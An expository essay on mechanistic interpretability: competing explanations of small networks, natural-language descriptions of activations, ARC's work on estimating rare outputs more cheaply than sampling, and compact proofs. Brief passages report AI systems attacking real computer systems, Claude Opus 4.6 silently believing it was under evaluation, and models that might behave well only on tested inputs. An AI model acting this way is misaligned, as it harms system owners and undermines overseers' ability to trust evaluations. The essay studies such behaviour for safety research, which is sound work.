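More than one program may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical tasks such as exclusive-or. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation instead of stopping at the first that worked.

One of their tests uses *interchange interventions*. Researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its internal activity with the activity from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would under the proposed algorithm. The score is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The first exclusive-or network from earlier can serve as an example. In it, h1 is max(0, x + y), h2 is max(0, x + y − 1) and the output is h1 − 2 × h2.

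One reading of the network is that h1 is positive if at least one input is 1, h2 is positive if both are 1, and the answer is 1 if h1 is positive and h2 is not. To test this, we run the network with both inputs at 1, which makes h1 equal to 2 and h2 equal to 1. We then set h2 to 0, its value when only one input is 1. Under this reading, the answer should now be 1. The network outputs 2, which counts as 1 if we treat every output above a half as 1. The reading also passes every other swap of this kind.

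Another possible reading is that h1 and h2 together record how many inputs are 1, and the answer is 1 if that number is exactly one. If we swap both values at once, the network always gives the answer for the input they came from. This is what the reading implies, so it also gets a perfect score.

Two explanations that seem to conflict may be the same explanation at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude that possibility by comparing only explanations of the same behaviour that simplify the network in the same way. They still found conflicts at every stage. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, many different circuits computed exclusive-or perfectly by themselves, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several consistent ways. Two different algorithms matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, and each matched it in more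 than one place.

It is unclear how worrying this is for larger networks. Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong reading. Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 inputs, and there the Clock formula clearly failed to fit the Pizza network. But a larger network also has far more parts that might match a reading, and nobody can check all the candidates, so a researcher who finds one readable circuit in a language model usually can't tell whether there is another just as good.

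### Translations that do all the work

A related difficulty is how to translate between a network's activity and the steps of a program. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be.

The basic idea of the proof is that if each input puts the network into a slightly different internal state, a translation can use a table to look up which input produced a given state. It can then run any algorithm we like on that input and report the algorithm's intermediate results as the meaning of the state. Such a translation could make Nanda's network appear to add by counting up one at a time. The match would also hold under interchange interventions, because for each combination of intermediate results, the table only has to supply some state from which the network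 gives the output that the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used language models with random weights and a task that requires working out, for example, that if Mary and John went to a shop and John gave a drink to someone, it was Mary. The models couldn't do the task, but a flexible enough translation matched them perfectly to an algorithm that can. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988, when he argued that under a loose enough mapping, any ordinary object, even a rock, carries out every finite computation.

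The natural remedy is to restrict the translation. Nanda and colleagues used a *linear* one, in which each quantity in the program is a fixed weighted sum of neuron activities. That leaves little room for the translation to do the adding itself. But Sutter and colleagues point out that a restriction needs a justification. A linear translation will miss any information that networks store in more complicated ways, so researchers must first have some idea of how networks represent things. Another option, which follows from Chaitin's view that understanding is compression, is to count the length of the translation as part of the program. A table with an entry for every state would then make the explanation longer than the network it explains.

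Méloux and colleagues discuss three responses to the problem of several explanations. Researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network, even if others do so equally well. They could adopt stricter criteria, hoping that only one explanation meets them. Or they could require several kinds of evidence for each explanation, as Nanda and colleagues did when they examined weights, neurons and scores separately. The first response is sensible for someone who wants to fix a particular fault. It suits the what-if account less well, because two programs that have given the same results on every test so far may give different results for a change that nobody has tried.

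### From complete programs to descriptions in words

By the end of 2026, two of the largest teams had turned to other work. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the Anthropic team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. Complete accounts have proved difficult, and the team now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

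Lindsey's reasons are as much about urgency as difficulty. Claude and other AI systems have engaged in unwanted behaviour, including attacks on real computer systems, and investigators need to know what led to it. Models have also become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write. A partial tool that works now may therefore be more useful than a complete account in ten years.

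The team has had more success translating internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. The first describes in words a list of numbers from inside the original model, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

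Training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Unlike a program, even a perfectly accurate description would show only what the model represents at one moment, as if someone had printed the contents of a computer's memory in English. It wouldn't show how the model got there or what it will do next.

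Other researchers still want the whole program, and some are more hopeful than before. Cammarata, who worked on the curve detectors, retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata also gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. When each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions fit them. If these results hold up, researchers may not need replacement models with millions of artificial features, but they would still have to work out the algorithm that the neurons implement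 together.

Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of readable networks, up to one as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to look for the same circuits in ordinary models. They concede that the circuits for complex behaviour would be so large that people might need AI systems to understand them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that no simple description fits, in which case a complete program would exist but nobody could read it.

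Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, thinks the field has put too much effort into partly understanding huge models and too little into completely understanding slightly complicated ones. The Alignment Research Center released a collection of tiny networks that perform algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that Hilton's team more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and they failed to fully understand the next largest they studied seriously, which has 432. The network that Nanda and colleagues explained has more than 200,000, so size can't be the only obstacle. Its task has a neat mathematical structure that was already known, which gave Nanda's team something to look for. Hilton's team also has a more demanding standard for full understanding.

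## Whether an explanation should do better than running the network

Anyone who has a network's files can estimate its average behaviour by sampling, which means running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. Hilton's colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, want an explanation of the network to give an estimate at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. ARC's November 2025 post *Competing with sampling* sets this goal. Having a copy of the network only makes sampling possible, so a more accurate estimate has to come from something else.

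### What sampling costs

Sampling works well for common events and badly for rare ones. Suppose a network gives a certain output with a small probability p, and we run it n times. We expect to see the output np times, and the count typically varies by about √(np). The relative error is therefore about

√(np) / np = 1/√(np)

To get this down to 10%, np has to be 100. If the output has a probability of one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. With only 100,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that we never see the output and estimate its probability as zero.

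ARC cares about rare outputs because a single catastrophic action by a powerful AI model could be too many. Its post gives an example of how knowing a mechanism could help. Suppose a program checks a model's outputs and labels one catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds once in a million runs, and someone who has studied the model knows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly to within 10% would take 10²⁰ runs. Estimating each condition's probability equally precisely takes 300 million runs in total, and multiplying the three results gives an error of about 17%.

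### Estimates that don't generalise from examples

ARC wants estimates to be *mechanistic*, meaning they follow from the network's structure and not from a sample of its behaviour. ARC has no formal definition of the word, but Michael Winer of ARC offers a rule of thumb that we should never assume behaviour we haven't seen resembles behaviour we have.

The rule has odd consequences. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, so it has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a rough argument from its weights suggests that its average output is 0. We try 100 inputs and get a 1 every time. Someone who relies on sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it would still use 0 for the untested inputs unless it had an argument that they behave similarly. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects that there is a short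 explanation of why, but the estimator can't give the right answer without it. This caution makes more sense for a model that might behave well only on the inputs people are likely to test.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network, that would let a mechanistic estimator match sampling. As first stated, the conjecture was too easy to satisfy, because an "explanation" could simply contain the average being estimated. ARC therefore requires the estimator to use the same explanation to do well on randomly chosen questions about the network.

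### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC's best results so far are on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied a simple kind of network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The inputs are drawn at random from the standard bell curve.

A single neuron shows how one can find an average without running anything. Let the neuron compute max(0, 3x + 4y), where x and y are independent inputs. The sum 3x + 4y also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of the neuron's output is then exactly

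5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99

Someone who ran the neuron 100 times and averaged the results would typically be wrong by about 0.29.

Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a bell curve or vary independently. Wu and colleagues track *cumulants*, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants measure how much the values vary and how they vary together, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. They calculate each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

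Wu and colleagues tested networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), their best methods needed about a thousandth of the computation that sampling needed for the same accuracy. With four hidden layers (327,680 weights), they needed between a hundredth and a tenth as much. With eight, the methods started to do worse than sampling when they included fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the methods often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to make them fast.

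The advantage was greater for rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's value would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs is no better than always answering "never" once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. Their method still had an error of less than 30% when the probability was about 1 in 570,000. By the formula above, sampling would need about 6.3 million runs to match that.

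In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these methods. The first phase used networks with 256 neurons per layer and 32 layers. A contestant who writes as jamesrahenry reports that, among the published methods, sampling with cleverly chosen inputs outperformed pure formulas. He also tested other network sizes and found that formulas did better up to a depth of about 24 layers at a width of 64, and up to a depth of more than 48 layers at a width of 1,024. For the second phase, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specifies networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, which should suit formulas better if he is right.

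These are successes at estimation, but a random network hasn't learned an algorithm to explain. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random and training then changes it. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and an estimator would need information about which ones to follow. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to supply that information.

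Large models are much further out of reach. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that if he generates simple mathematics problems and wants to know how many GPT-5.6 will solve, "all I can do is run it". He puts the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

### Rare outputs of trained language models

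Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had already studied trained networks in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often small transformers would rank a particular word or symbol as most likely to come next, given random inputs of a certain kind, such as English text or strings of hexadecimal digits.

They compared two families of methods. *Activation extrapolation* measures the numbers inside the network on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to extreme values. For example, if a symbol comes first only when some internal number is 4.75 standard deviations above its mean, and that number follows a bell curve, the symbol will come first about once in a million inputs. A few thousand runs are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation. But the estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where there are no observations and the numbers in a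 real network may not follow a bell curve.

*Importance sampling* instead looks for inputs that make the rare output more likely, runs the network on those, and corrects for having favoured them. Suppose the output occurs only after one particular phrase, which appears in one input in a million. If we put the phrase in half of our test inputs, we have made it 500,000 times as common, so we count each occurrence of the output as 1/500,000. In 100 runs we would see the output about 50 times, and our estimate would be

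50 × (1/500,000) / 100 = 1/1,000,000

This table gives the average loss over eight kinds of input in two sets of their results. Lower is better, and a perfect estimate has a loss of 0.

| Method | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| the same guess every time | 6.47 | 6.87 |
| extrapolation from a single bell curve | 5.77 | 6.12 |
| a more elaborate extrapolation | 3.82 | 4.94 |
| importance sampling, version 1 | 2.22 | 3.23 |
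| importance sampling, version 2 | 3.29 | 3.16 |

A single bell curve was hardly better than a constant guess. The more elaborate extrapolation did better, and both kinds of importance sampling did better still. According to Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the methods that look inside the network nevertheless beat ordinary sampling.

Importance sampling did best by searching for inputs that produce the output, and it works without an explanation of why they do. But it fails if the search misses the inputs that matter. In the example above, a search that never found the phrase would give an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with an adaptive search over a trained model's internal activity. It stresses that finding one failure differs from estimating how likely failures are, and that ARC's guarantees cover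 only random networks.

### Proofs that are shorter than checking everything

An estimate can be wrong, so some researchers ask for a proof instead. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower limits on the accuracy of one-layer, attention-only transformers that find the largest number in a list.

One can always prove exactly how accurate such a network is by running it on every possible list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴ runs, or almost 17 million, but someone could complete the proof without learning anything about how the network works. A shorter proof has to cover many lists at once, which requires knowing something those lists have in common.

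Here is a simplified example of such a proof. Suppose the network divides its attention among the four numbers, giving each number k a share proportional to eᵏ, and names the largest number correctly whenever that number gets at least 80% of the attention. We can check both facts with at most a few thousand calculations. If the largest number is at least 3 more than each of the others, its share is at least

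e³/(e³ + 3) = 0.87

so the network must be right. Lists of this kind make up 85% of the total, as we can find by counting instead of running the network. This proves that the network is at least 85% accurate.

The network may be right almost every time. On the list 40, 39, 5, 2, the largest number gets only 73% of the attention, so our proof has to count the answer as wrong even if it is right. A longer proof could handle near ties separately and bring the limit closer to the true accuracy. There is therefore a trade-off between a proof's length and its *tightness*, which is how close the proven limit comes to the truth.

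This gives a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as turning an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed limit on performance. If the explanation is false or vague, the limit will be weak or the proof will be long. Someone who wrongly believed that our network attends most to the first number in the list would find no short proof of 85%, because the steps they needed would be false.

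Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding the mechanism shortens proofs, and that tighter limits go with more faithful explanations. But they couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof that covers how the network turns the number it attends to into an output. The proofs also gave them no important new insight into the networks.

Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle *compounding structureless errors*. An explanation never fits a trained network perfectly, and the remaining errors follow no pattern that a proof can use, so the proof has to assume that they all do as much harm as possible. If 100 small errors can each shift a score by up to 0.01 in either direction, the proof must allow for a total shift of 1. But if the errors are equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.1 or less. In a larger network,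 the errors from one part also feed into the next, until the proven limit is too weak to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which is close to what ARC is trying to do.

### What worst-case results imply for trained networks

Both approaches need someone to find the explanation first. A network with 1,000 parts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible circuits, so nobody can try them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025), shows that finding the smallest circuit for a behaviour is computationally hard in the worst case. Roughly, a method that was fast on every network could also be used to quickly solve a large family of logic puzzles and scheduling problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

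A result like this covers all networks, including ones designed to be difficult. For example, someone could build a network that outputs 1 exactly when its input solves a certain logic puzzle. Working out whether the network ever outputs 1 would then mean working out whether the puzzle has a solution. Networks that training produces through many small adjustments may be easier to explain. The researchers who worked out how a small network does modular addition didn't need a method that works on every network. People who want to understand a network also don't usually need its smallest circuit, though finding one nearly as small can be hard too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees, which a worst-case result doesn't rule out.

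But trained networks could still be hard to explain. Winer points out that most cryptographers believe one can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from the scrambled code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would not help. ARC proposes building the explanation during training, by recording each piece of structure as it appears. This would work only if explaining a network doesn't take much more effort than training it. Christiano considers that less likely than not, although he is fairly confident that good explanations exist.

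A different limit applies when a network has memorised unrelated facts. Suppose it has memorised the answers to a million yes-or-no questions, with each answer decided by a coin toss. By the counting argument behind program-size complexity, hardly any such list has a description much shorter than a million bits, so no explanation could be both short and complete.

This seems less serious than it sounds, because we can still describe how the network stores the answers and finds the right one. That description could be short, and the answers would be data that the network looks up. Winer discusses a related idea from computer science called *sophistication*, which measures only the part of a description that captures a pattern and leaves out what looks random. A language model has memorised a great many facts, so an explanation of it may be very long regardless of how hard its methods are to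 understand.

*Competing with sampling* includes a similar case. A network takes 100 bits but uses only the first ten, and its outputs for the 1,024 combinations of those ten look random. An explanation can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but there is no reason why the average is 49% and not 50%, so the estimator has to check the combinations. If it has time for only 512, it can count the rest as half 1s and half 0s, and will typically be wrong by about 1.1 percentage points. Ordinary sampling with 512 runs will typically be wrong by 2.2. The explanation helps, but not much, which is why ARC conjectures only that explanations can match sampling, not that they can beat it every time.

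### Efficient estimation and understanding

One objection is that this test measures how efficiently someone can make estimates, not whether they understand the network. ARC partly accepts this. It writes that an explanation "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net", and contrasts the "full, algorithmic understanding" it wants with the partial, human kind that most interpretability researchers look for. If ARC succeeded completely, an algorithm might take a huge explanation as input and correctly calculate that a model will cause a catastrophe once in a billion runs, without anyone being able to say why.

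The results on rare outputs also support the objection. Importance sampling gave good estimates without an explanation, so a good estimate alone is weak evidence of understanding. This is why ARC adds that the estimate must be mechanistic, but its argument then depends on a term ARC hasn't defined precisely.

The test is better at exposing incomplete explanations. A description of a network might be convincing and predict many of its outputs, but if it gives worse estimates than running the network, it probably leaves out something that affects the network's behaviour. Compact proofs can also reveal such gaps, and because shorter proofs are preferred, they come closer to what a person could follow.

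Estimating averages can also be a fairer test than predicting single outputs. No one knows a shortcut to the millionth entry of Rule 30's centre column, but we can prove from the rule that exactly half of all starting rows give a 1 there. Someone who estimated that fraction by running the rule from 100 random starting rows would typically be off by 5 percentage points. Reasoning from the rule gives a better answer with almost no work, and also lets us explain why the answer is right.
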